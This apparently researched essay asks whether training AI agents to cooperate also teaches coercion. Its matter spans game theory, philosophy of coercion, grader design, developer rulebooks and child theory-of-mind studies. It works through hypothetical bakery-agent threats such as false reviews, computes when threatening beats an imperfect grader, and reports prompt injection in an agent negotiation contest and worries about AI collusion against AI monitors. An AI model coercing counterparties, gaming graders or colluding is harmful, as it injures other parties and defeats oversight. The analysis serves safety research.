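# Training AI systems to cooperate without training them to coerce

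## The question and the background it needs

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems can help people, organisations and other AI systems reach arrangements that leave all of them better off. Its problems range from self-driving cars merging in traffic to software agents negotiating contracts for their owners. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, and co-authors mostly at the AI company DeepMind wrote the field's founding agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020). It sorts the skills needed for cooperation into four groups: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems.

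Towards the end, the agenda notes that many of these skills also serve coercion, which it defines as efforts to get something from another party through threats or the use of force. An agent that understands what its partner needs also knows where the partner is vulnerable. To communicate with a party whose interests differ from its own, an agent must learn to send messages that the other side will take as honest, and a blackmailer needs the same skill. Promises and threats both work only if the other side believes them. Understanding how institutions work can also help someone to extract obedience from others or to bend an institution towards narrow interests.

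Cooperation also depends directly on coercion. People who sign a contract each accept a penalty for breaking it, and the penalty is a large part of why they can rely on each other. A developer who removed everything coercive might therefore lose some of the cooperation too. Dafoe and colleagues think that rivalry between groups plausibly drove the great advances in cooperation in both biological and cultural evolution. Rivalry also suits machine learning, because opponents who improve along with the learner give it gradually harder lessons. But agents that learn teamwork this way may also learn to threaten. The agenda's discussion ends with the question of whether, even if competition is useful for teaching cooperation, developers can separate the cooperative gains from the coercive ones and give their systems the cooperative ones first.

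Dafoe and colleagues left the question open but suggested where to look. Cheap talk, or messages that use no resources and bind nobody, may favour cooperation because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Commitments that need every party's consent, such as legal contracts, may also favour it, whereas one party can issue a threat alone. They also mention trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations, all of which may help honest agents more than deceivers.

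### Where a trainer can intervene

Most of these agents are built on language models. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting an enormous body of existing text. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, might be a human rating or the profit from a simulated sale.

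Pretraining changes the 2020 question somewhat. Dafoe and colleagues wrote from the perspective of deep learning and reinforcement learning, where a designer could imagine an agent acquiring its social skills inside the games it played. A language model has already trained on text full of negotiations, promises, swindles and ransom demands before it plays its first negotiation game. The trainer therefore has to ask what the model learned from that text as well as what the games add.

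A trainer can try to keep a model from coercing others in three ways. The first is to choose which games the model plays, against whom, and what it is rewarded for. The second is to limit its skill at coercion, either by removing material about coercion from the pretraining text or by training the finished model further so that it loses the skill. The third is to leave the skill alone and make the model less willing to use it.

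Ability here means what a model can do when it tries, including after further training meant to bring the skill out. Willingness means what it tends to do, or agrees to do when asked. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that Dafoe helped to found and that funds research in the field, calls these "capabilities" and "propensities" in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*. When a model refuses to write a ransom note, we learn something about its willingness but very little about how effective the note would have been.

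The distinction matters just as much for cooperation. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe separated cooperative skill from a cooperative disposition. He agreed that chatbots are nice, but said that they mostly deal with one user at a time and that nobody yet knew how good they were at solving cooperation problems. He also doubted that the niceness would last in bargaining, because each side will want an agent that represents it faithfully, and a generous agent gives away its owner's money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* also makes exploitability a central concern, because few people would deploy an agent that cooperates no matter what the other side does. It adds that some tendencies, such as punitiveness, can support cooperation in one context and contribute to conflict in another.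 Training a model to be gentle in all circumstances is therefore a poor answer to the question, even if the training succeeds.

### Mixed motives and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation and coercion can both arise in mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two agents that want exactly the same thing have no reason to threaten each other, and two agents have no joint gain to find if one's gain is always the other's loss. Almost all other cases fall between these extremes. Dafoe and colleagues point to a standard catalogue of games in which two players have two options each. It distinguishes games only by how the players rank the outcomes, which gives 144 games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

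The Cooperative AI Foundation concentrates on this middle ground because it believes that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives (*Research Grants 2025*, 2025). According to its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), better communication and reasoning should gradually fix failures between agents that share a goal, but growing general capabilities may make outcomes worse when goals differ.

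The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual simple model of a mixed-motive setting. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one more point by defecting: 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Understanding the game better would not help, since both already know all of it, and talking would not help either, since each would still have a reason to defect afterward.

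A commitment can help. Suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, B cooperates. B now gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues use this example to show why conditional commitments are valuable.

But A can also use the same device to get B to cooperate on much worse terms. Suppose A binds itself to defect if B defects, and to cooperate only 40 per cent of the time if B cooperates. B can expect 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so B still does best to cooperate. A can expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. Together they can expect 4.8, compared with 6 from full cooperation. Whether A has coerced B or only driven a hard bargain depends on how one defines a threat, but A uses the same ability to bind itself as it did when the terms were better for B.

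### Would the coercive gains cancel out?

Failing to separate the skills might do little harm. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare on balance. One of their reasons is that cooperation, almost by definition, benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. Another is that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones.

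The reason that bears on coercion is that if research on cooperation unavoidably makes every agent better at coercion, the coercive gains should largely offset one another. Two chess players who take the same lessons, for example, gain little advantage over each other. But the cooperative gains should add up, because each agent benefits when its partners become better at cooperating.

In a made-up example, two firms divide a joint profit of 100 in proportion to their skill at coercion. They are equally skilled, so each gets 50. Their agents then learn to cooperate better, which raises the profit to 120. If both agents also become four times as good at coercion, the shares stay equal and each firm gets 60. If only one does, its firm gets four fifths of the profit, or 96, and the other firm gets 24, less than half of the 50 it got before.

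So the argument depends on gains that are evenly spread, and "evenly" is ambiguous. Economists describe struggles of this kind with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort or strength into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) compared two families of these formulas, one in which success depends on the ratio of the two sides' commitments to the contest and one in which it depends on the difference between them. In the simplest version of each, if x and y are the coercive skill of A and B, A's share is x / (x + y) in the ratio form and 1 / (1 + e^(y − x)) in the difference form.

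| Skill of A and of B | A's share, ratio form | A's share, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1, before training | 67% | 73% |
| 4 and 2, after both double | 67% | 88% |
| 3 and 2, after both gain one unit | 60% | 73% |

In the ratio form, doubling both sides' skills leaves the division unchanged, while adding one unit to each helps the weaker side. In the difference form, adding one unit to each changes nothing, but doubling both favours the stronger side. Someone who claims that mutual gains cancel therefore has to specify what kind of gain the training produces and how skill turns into success, and the chess analogy doesn't settle either point.

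It also hides a difference between attack and defence. A chess lesson improves both, but practice at making threats need not make an agent equally good at resisting them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied a related problem in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, which models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, growing investment in the conflict favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. These are simple models of other kinds of conflict, so they can't be used to forecast outcomes for negotiating agents, but they show that growth on both sides can shift the balance between attacker and defender.

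Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fits transfers of wealth best. When a threat moves money from one party to another, one gains what the other loses, but carrying out a threat to destroy something leaves less for everyone. Their answer is deterrence, and they note that states with nuclear weapons have greatly moderated their aggression towards one another.

Deterrence has drawbacks for both sides, however, even when their threats balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which Dafoe co-wrote, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that still break out are large.

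The other half of the argument, that cooperative gains add up, holds only for those who take part in the cooperation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe called the general hypothesis "probably true", but he also worried that AI systems might cooperate far better with each other than with people, who would then be left behind as trading partners. He thought collusion was probably among the programme's biggest safety downsides, because many safety methods rely on one AI system to check another.

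I don't expect cancellation to protect a person who bargains without an agent, or with last year's model, against a firm with the newest one. The cancellation argument is more persuasive when well-matched parties are dividing money. Anyone who trains a system for general release has to plan for both cases.

### Differential development

The Cooperative AI Foundation bases its policy on differential development, not on cancellation. Differential development is the idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. The usual example is that seat belts save more lives if they come before fast cars.

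Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin applied the idea to this field in a seminar, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). They argued that the Foundation should favour skills that reliably improve social welfare over skills that are dangerously dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm. They added that nobody can know whether such progress is happening without a way to define and measure it. The Foundation now states the policy in similar terms and gives the example of commitment, which can secure a mutually beneficial agreement or back a coercive threat.

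Choosing what to favour is harder. *Back-fire Risks*, teaching material from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others as dual-use, including the ability to reason about other minds and the ability to punish. That covers most of what a negotiator needs. The material also acknowledges that it is not yet clear what differential development would look like in cooperative AI. In practice, researchers consider the risks each time they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and the Foundation advises them to consult safety-minded colleagues.

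The Cooperative AI Foundation also treats the matter as unsettled in its grantmaking, and has asked for research into whether, and how far, differential development of cooperative capabilities is possible. For 2025 and 2026 it gave Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop practical measures of coercive capabilities in AI systems. Some of these capabilities are also essential for cooperation. A larger call for proposals followed in 2026, with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and other funders. The Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is about agents that act for different owners on shared digital infrastructure, where one owner's agent could coerce another's.

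Some researchers would rather not teach AI systems social skills early. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that one group, in which he included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prefer systems that excel at something like materials science but remain socially and strategically simple, so that people could manage them more easily. By his account, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman agree that advanced systems must be able to cooperate but expect the skill to come as a by-product of general progress. In a personal post, *Cooperative AI*, a member of the Foundation's staff similarly says that the capabilities behind deception and extortion are developing anyway, outside the field. If that is right, a developer who declines to train for cooperation will still get a model with some skill at coercion.

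## Deciding what counts as coercion

A trainer who wants to discourage coercion must first be able to recognise it. A human labeller, or an automatic grader such as another language model with written instructions, reads each message and marks it as coercive or not, and the trainer uses those labels to train the system. The definition "getting something from another party through threats or force" is too loose to guide the labelling, because people disagree about what a threat is.

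Philosophers have argued over the point since Robert Nozick published an essay on coercion in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's account, in which P coerces Q out of doing A if and only if six things are true:

1. P wants to stop Q from doing A.
2. P communicates something to Q.
3. The message indicates that P will respond to A in a way that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
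4. Q believes the message.
5. Q doesn't do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make P's response less likely.

The same conditions, reworded, cover pushing someone into an act. A grader can judge the first three from P's message and its context, but the last three depend on Q. Under Nozick's account, a threat that Q defies is at most attempted coercion. That makes sense for a court deciding whether Q signed a contract freely, but it would be a strange rule for training, because a model would lose reward for threatening a buyer only if the buyer gave in.

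*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by what happens to the target's situation. A trainer needs an account that focuses on the coercer. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond usefully distinguishes coercion, which requires the attempt to succeed, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt itself. A grader should score coerciveness and count bluffs as coercive.

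### Threats, offers and the baseline

Nozick's third condition also fits ordinary commerce. A travel agent who says "pay, or you get no holiday" makes keeping one's money less attractive. To distinguish this from robbery, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers what happens if the target complies and what happens if the target refuses. It then compares the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, the position the target would otherwise be in. A robber's victim who refuses gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who refuses the travel agent gets no holiday, but wouldn't have got a free one anyway, so the agent has not made a threat.

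The test becomes difficult when "otherwise" could mean either what the target expects or what the target is owed. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. The slave expects to be beaten anyway, so refusing changes nothing and the proposal is an offer by that baseline. But the owner owes it to the slave not to beat them at all, and by that baseline the proposal is a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the target prefers. Michael Gorr suggested using the target's preferences in every case, but people would prefer free electricity, so a power company would be coercing any customer it cut off for not paying.

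Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard work, judged coercion mainly by what the target is owed. His test has two parts. First, the proposer must threaten to leave the target worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. Second, the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main dispute about such "moralised" accounts. Defenders argue that only a moral judgement separates an employer's "sleep with me or I will fire you", which looks coercive, from "do your job or I will fire you", which doesn't. Opponents point to a police officer who tells a gunman "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer is in the right, but is surely coercing the gunman. Opponents also object that these accounts are circular, because if coercion means wrongful pressure, we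 can't argue that an act is wrong because it is coercive.

Each baseline has a practical weakness in training. The baseline of what one party owes another depends on contracts, law and custom, and the transcript a grader reads may include none of these. The expected baseline needs less background, but a learning agent can exploit it. If harm becomes routine, an agent can sell relief from it, and the grader will record an offer rather than a threat. Protection rackets work this way, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such exploits.

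A workable rule compares the proposal with the position the other party would be in if no proposal had been made, corrected for any wrong the proposer is already doing. David Zimmerman argued for a similar correction, using the example of an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone there from building a boat. The wages are better than nothing, but the right comparison is with the position the person would be in if the employer stopped interfering.

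Wertheimer's second part, whether the target had a reasonable choice, is less useful here. It matters most for judging whether the target is to blame or has validly consented. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break your window unless you kill a person. The threat wrongfully interferes with you, but it would hardly excuse the killing. Some philosophers conclude that "coercion" covers several concepts for different purposes. A trainer cares about the sender's conduct, so a small threat still counts as coercion, though a grader might penalize it less.

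Force needs a separate check. Nozick considered only proposals, but an AI agent with access to tools can lock a rival's account without proposing anything, and a grader that reads only messages would miss this.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

A labeller also needs to distinguish coercion from persuasion and deception. Persuasion gives the other party reasons, such as evidence that the goods are worth the price. Deception gives the other party false beliefs. Coercion attaches a penalty to refusal, and can leave the other party's beliefs accurate. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for AI agents in *Inter-Agent Influence*. They define coercion by its penalties, so they don't need to claim that a threatened program feels fear.

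Manipulation is harder to define. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier definitions and found that they draw on four features: whether the system had an incentive to influence someone, whether it intended to, whether the influence was covert, and whether it did harm. Covertness best distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and threats. People usually know when someone is trying to persuade them, and a threat works only if someone notices it, but a manipulated person may not know there is anything to resist.

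Carroll and colleagues also explain why these features are hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them covertly may prompt them to say yes, and they may be wrong about how the system works. Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, but researchers have no agreed way to establish this. Labelling coercion can avoid much of this difficulty because the proposal is usually stated openly. The grader can look at the stated consequences of refusal without considering the model's inner workings.

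Manipulation between machines can look unlike human manipulation. Michelle Vaccaro analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from a competition at MIT. According to the French technology site Clubic, one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that led opponents to reveal private information. This technique, known as prompt injection, involves no threat and offers no reasons, so a grader that could label tactics only as persuasion or coercion would have no suitable label for it.

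Exploitation also deserves a separate label. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lists it separately from coercion, deception and domination among the ways AI systems can wrong people. A party in a much stronger position may take nearly all the gains from a deal without threatening anyone. A developer may well want to limit that, but a model that confuses it with coercion will learn both concepts incorrectly.

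### Four messages from a bakery

Suppose a bakery is selling a loaf to a café. The bakery would accept 1 dollar or more, and the café would pay up to 2. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still trade. Any price in between leaves both better off and divides 1 dollar of gain between them. The bakery might send any of the four messages below.

| Message | If the café refuses or breaches | Compared with what it expected | Compared with what it is owed |
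|---|---|---|---|
| "1.80 or I walk away" | It has no loaf | No worse | No worse |
| "1.80 or I post false reviews" | It has no loaf and loses customers | Worse | Worse |
| "1.80 or I end our standing supply" | It has no loaf and no morning pastries | Worse | Depends on the supply agreement |
| "If you breach, you pay the penalty we both signed" | It pays the agreed penalty | No worse | No worse |

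"1.80 or I walk away" is an offer on either baseline. The bakery is bargaining hard, since it wants 80 cents of the gain and leaves the café 20, but a café that refuses is no worse off than if the two had never talked. Joan McGregor would look at power instead of baselines, and would count the message as coercive if the café had no other supplier and faced serious harm without the loaf. Most accounts would call that exploitation rather than coercion, unless the bakery itself had driven the other suppliers away.

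"1.80 or I post false reviews" is a threat on either baseline. Yet the price is the same as before, and a café that pays it is still 20 cents better off than with no deal. A grader that checked only the final price, or only whether both sides had gained, would give the two sales the same score, so it has to read the conversation to tell them apart.

The threat also raises the price the bakery can charge. If false reviews would cost the café 50 cents for each loaf, it will pay up to 2.50 a loaf to avoid them. At 2.30, it loses 30 cents on each loaf but avoids losing 50. Cooperation can't produce that outcome, because the café would have been better off if the bakery had never written to it.

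Whether "1.80 or I end our standing supply" is a threat depends on the baseline. The café expected its pastries tomorrow, so losing the supply would leave it worse off than it expected. If a contract requires the deliveries, the bakery is threatening to break it, and the message is a threat whether the baseline is what the café expected or what it is owed. If either side may end the arrangement at any time, the bakery owes no further deliveries and is setting new terms for future business. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

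Informal promises fall between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* treat a threat to break a contract as presumably a rights violation, but leave open whether a threat to break a promise is one. They also mention Nozick's example of a drug dealer who will stop selling to an addicted regular customer unless the customer assaults someone. The dealer owes nobody drugs, but the customer expects them and would prefer that baseline, so the proposal is a threat under Nozick's rule. The same rule would count against the bakery.

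It helps to ask why the bakery would end the supply. If the pastries lose money at the current price, it has a reason to stop delivering whatever the café decides about the loaf. If they are profitable and the bakery would cancel them only to punish a refusal, it is using the café's dependence to pressure it over an unrelated deal. A labeller who knows neither the contract nor the reason should mark the message as undecided.

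Suppose a bakery tells a café, "If you breach, you pay the penalty we both signed." A grader that looks for "if you do this, you will suffer that" would flag this as a threat. But the bakery is only restating a penalty that the café already accepted in return for something, so it isn't coercing the café. That would change if the bakery had forced the café to sign. A grader may therefore need information about how an agreement was made as well as its terms.

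### What a wrong label teaches

Suppose a model playing the bakery receives its profit on each loaf as reward and loses 1 point whenever the grader marks a message as coercive. If the grader wrongly marks "1.80 or I walk away", the model earns 0.80 − 1 = −0.20. It would do better to accept 1.20 and earn 0.20. Over many rounds it learns to take low offers and never to mention leaving, so the grader's mistake reduces its owner's profit.

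If the grader misses the threat of false reviews, the model can charge 2.50 and earn 1.50, more than the whole gain from honest trade. If the grader catches a fraction p of these threats and the café always pays, the model can expect to earn 1.50 − p by threatening. Honest bargaining at 1.80 earns 0.80, so threatening earns more unless the grader catches at least 70 per cent of threats. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but the model also loses more with each false alarm, which makes it more timid.

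Training can go wrong in either direction when a model warns a partner that it might stop supplying them. If the model is always penalized for the warning, it may stay in a bad supply relationship because it can't say that it might leave. If it is never penalized, it may learn to make partners dependent and then threaten to cut them off. When it is unclear whether a case counts as coercion, leaving it out of the reward is probably safer than forcing a label on it, but the model then gets no direct guidance on some of the situations that matter most.

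### Strikes, sanctions, warnings and counter-threats

A strike has the same structure as the supply message. The employer expected work to continue, so a union that threatens to stop it makes the employer worse off by that standard. Whether the workers owed the work depends on their contracts and the law. Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 1923 that workers who withhold labour and owners who withhold access to a factory are coercing each other, which he meant as a description, not a criticism.

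Zwolinski, in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), objects that by the same reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. A grader built on Hale's definition would mark every refusal to trade as coercion, including "1.80 or I walk away". Zwolinski instead identifies coercion by facts about how one party restricts another's options, then judges separately how much it matters by asking how important the lost options are and what alternatives remain. Graders could separate the two steps in the same way, by recording what the message threatens in one field and whether the threat is acceptable in another.

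Two fields also help graders handle lawful sanctions. A regulator who writes "fix the brakes or we will fine you" is making a threat and is entitled to make it. With a single label, the grader must either mark the regulator as a wrongdoer or record that the threatened fine is not pressure.

But lawfulness alone can't settle the second field. Anyone may report a crime to the police, but a person who says "pay me or I will report you" is a blackmailer. Kiener describes a group of moralised views on which blackmail is illegitimate because it improperly links a permissible act to a demand. A bakery that says "pay your overdue bill or I will sue" is demanding the money it would sue for. If it says "pay 1.80 a loaf or I will report your kitchen to the health inspector", it is demanding payment for its silence about something unrelated to the price of bread.

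A warning describes harm that the speaker won't cause. "If you store the bread there, mice will eat it" gives the café useful information. People often disguise threats as warnings, so the grader should ask who controls the outcome. "It would be a pity if bad reviews appeared" can be a threat when the speaker is able to post them. A warning about an invented harm is deception. A remark such as "you'll pay for that", with no demand attached, is hostile but doesn't try to get anything, so it needs another label.

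The hardest case is a threat made to stop a threat. Suppose the café answers the bakery's threat with "post false reviews and I will sue you". This would make the bakery worse off than the expected baseline, so a grader using only that baseline would penalise both the victim and the aggressor, and a model trained on its labels would learn to give in to threats. The owed baseline does better, because nobody is entitled to post false reviews without consequences. Immanuel Kant defended legal coercion on similar grounds, as a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom. But both sides of a real quarrel usually say the other started it, and an agent that learns to justify threats as self-defence will have a reason to see attacks where there are none. The grader therefore needs the earlier messages and some limit on how far a response may exceed the harm it answers.

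### The rules developers have written

AI companies have begun to publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules apply to negotiation in different ways. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests. It should also not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. A business that deploys Claude may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for example through threats or false urgency.

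A rule against bypassing people's reason doesn't clearly cover a plain threat. The café that pays to avoid false reviews is reasoning well, which is why the threat works. The honesty requirement rules out posting the reviews, but not threatening to publish something true and embarrassing. To refuse to make that threat, Claude would have to rely on being considerate and on its broader judgement about harm.

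On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. These two can conflict in a bargain, because the user wants a good price and the harm would fall on someone else. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version also adds principles about following relevant social norms. These could help a model with cases such as the supply message, where what the parties may expect of each other often depends on custom.

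Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec in which a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline's customer service says that it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. So a broad instruction from the user does not permit the model to lie to the other side.

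The case is easy, though, and it concerns deception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to make difficult decisions. In a more instructive example, the user would tell the agent to threaten the airline with a damaging but truthful post. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Rules are easier for a grader to apply, but character may carry over better to cases nobody wrote down. Neither document fully describes how models behave now. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

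Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A negotiating agent would have to lose a sale if only a forbidden threat could win it. The trainer still has to specify which threats the rules forbid. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

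In October 2026 Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was drafting more specific rules for how its agents negotiate and consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. The company reportedly wants to know when an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how much it should distrust the other side's AI without becoming paranoid. It has also considered having users sign a document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

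Lawyers are a sensible model, since their profession has long combined loyalty to a client with duties to other people. A signed mandate would also give a grader evidence of what the user authorised. It would not show what the other party was owed, because a user can't sign away someone else's rights, and that is the fact missing from the supply message. The question about distrust raises the same problem of definition for the agent on the receiving side. An agent that mistakes "1.80 or I walk away" for a threat may retaliate against an honest seller, and one that mistakes a threat for hard bargaining may pay.

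## Understanding and communication serve both skills

An agent that has to tell a blackmailer from a hard bargainer must work out what the other side believes, wants and intends. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. It includes understanding beliefs about beliefs, as when a seller realises that the buyer thinks the seller is desperate. A negotiator must also be able to get the other side to believe what it says. Dafoe and colleagues treat both abilities as basic to cooperation and also useful for coercion. The two uses overlap closely even within a single negotiation.

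### One negotiation, move by move

Suppose a bakery's AI agent is negotiating a weekly bread order with a café owner. They have to settle the price and whether the bread arrives at 8 or 6 in the morning. Neither side knows the other's figures, which are in dollars per week.

| Delivery | Worth to the café | Cost to the bakery | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| 6 am | 190 | 110 | 80 |

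The agent starts by asking when the café opens. The owner says seven, and adds that business is slow and the lease comes up for renewal next month. The opening time suggests that early bread would be worth more to the café, so the agent can find the extra 20 dollars of joint gain. The agent also learns from the remark about the lease when trouble would hurt the café most.

The agent then proposes delivery at 8 for 130 dollars, and the owner says that 8 is fine. This is odd for a café that opens at 7. The owner is probably hiding a preference for early bread because they fear the bakery will charge a lot for it. An agent that works this out can offer delivery at 6 for 150 dollars, and each side gains 40 instead of 30. It can also use the same inference to bargain hard, though not coercively, by withdrawing its first offer and demanding 185 for delivery at 6, which leaves the café with a gain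 of 5.

Next, the owner has to believe the agent. The café opens at seven and needs its bread by then, so the agent says the bakery has never missed a delivery. If this is true and the owner believes it, the better deal goes ahead. But an agent that is good at sounding reliable could also convince the owner of a false claim, such as that another café has offered 180.

Finally, the agent could threaten that false reviews will appear in the week of the lease decision unless the café pays 200. If the reviews would cost the café 60, it will pay up to 250 to get the bread and avoid them. The agent used what it learned from its harmless first question to choose the threat and its timing. The owner will pay only if the threat is believable.

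But the two uses need somewhat different facts. The agent had to know how the café ranks the possible deals to find the better delivery time, whereas the threat required knowing what could hurt the café outside the deal. The owner can gain by revealing a preference for early bread, as long as the bakery doesn't overcharge for it, but has little reason to reveal a vulnerability. So an agent that was bad at uncovering what people hide would lose more of its coercive skill than of its cooperative skill. It would still lose some cooperative skill, because knowing about a vulnerability can also help an agent cooperate. For example, a friendly supplier who knew about the lease might let the café pay later.

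Better understanding can also damage cooperation even when nobody makes a threat. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, since there is no later round in which the other's goodwill would matter. If both players foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who can't follow each other's reasoning that far may go on cooperating.

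### Teaching children about other minds

A trainer needs to know whether teaching an agent to understand others will also make it deceive them. Some of the clearest experimental evidence comes from three-year-olds. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding et al., 2015) used a game in which a child hid a candy under one of two cups. The experimenter asked where it was and then chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by lying.

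The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes how researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth in all ten rounds and randomly divided them into two groups. One group had six sessions of theory-of-mind training, one every other day. In one exercise, the children found that a pencil box did not contain pencils, then had to work out what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect. The control group practised reasoning about quantities.

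When the children played the hiding game again, those with theory-of-mind training lied in about six rounds out of ten, while the control group lied in fewer than two. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives these figures in South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted more than a month.

Because the researchers assigned the children at random, the training itself probably caused the lying. This suggests that leaving examples of deception out of training may not be enough to prevent it. But the sample was small. The game also offered no way to win by cooperating, so the training might have improved cooperation just as much without the experiment showing it.

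A later experiment found that similar training can lead to kinder lies. In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 66 children aged nine and ten who had shown no sign of lying to spare the giver's feelings when given a disappointing present. About half then spent four weekly sessions discussing what story characters thought. Two weeks later, these children were more likely than the control group to tell a polite lie about a present, although the effect had faded by six months. Some of the stories involved persuasion and bluffing, so the children had practised reasoning about deceit as well as minds in general.

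Surveys of the wider literature also link theory of mind with both prosocial behaviour and lying. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, by Imuta, Henry and colleagues, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and helping, cooperating and comforting. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23 with lying, with no significant difference between selfish and kind lies. Both correlations are weak. When squared, they show that theory of mind accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in prosocial behaviour and 5 per cent of the variation in lying.

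Psychologists don't yet know which part of theory of mind matters most for lying. Zhao, Shang and colleagues tested 97 young children three times, about four months apart, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (2021). Children who understood that people want different things, and that people know only what they have had a chance to learn, later lied more. Understanding false beliefs, which the pencil-box exercise teaches, did not predict later lying. Ding's team used several exercises, so another one may have produced the effect. Someone who wants to teach an AI system only the safer parts of theory of mind would need to know which parts those are.

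### Knowing what others feel, and caring

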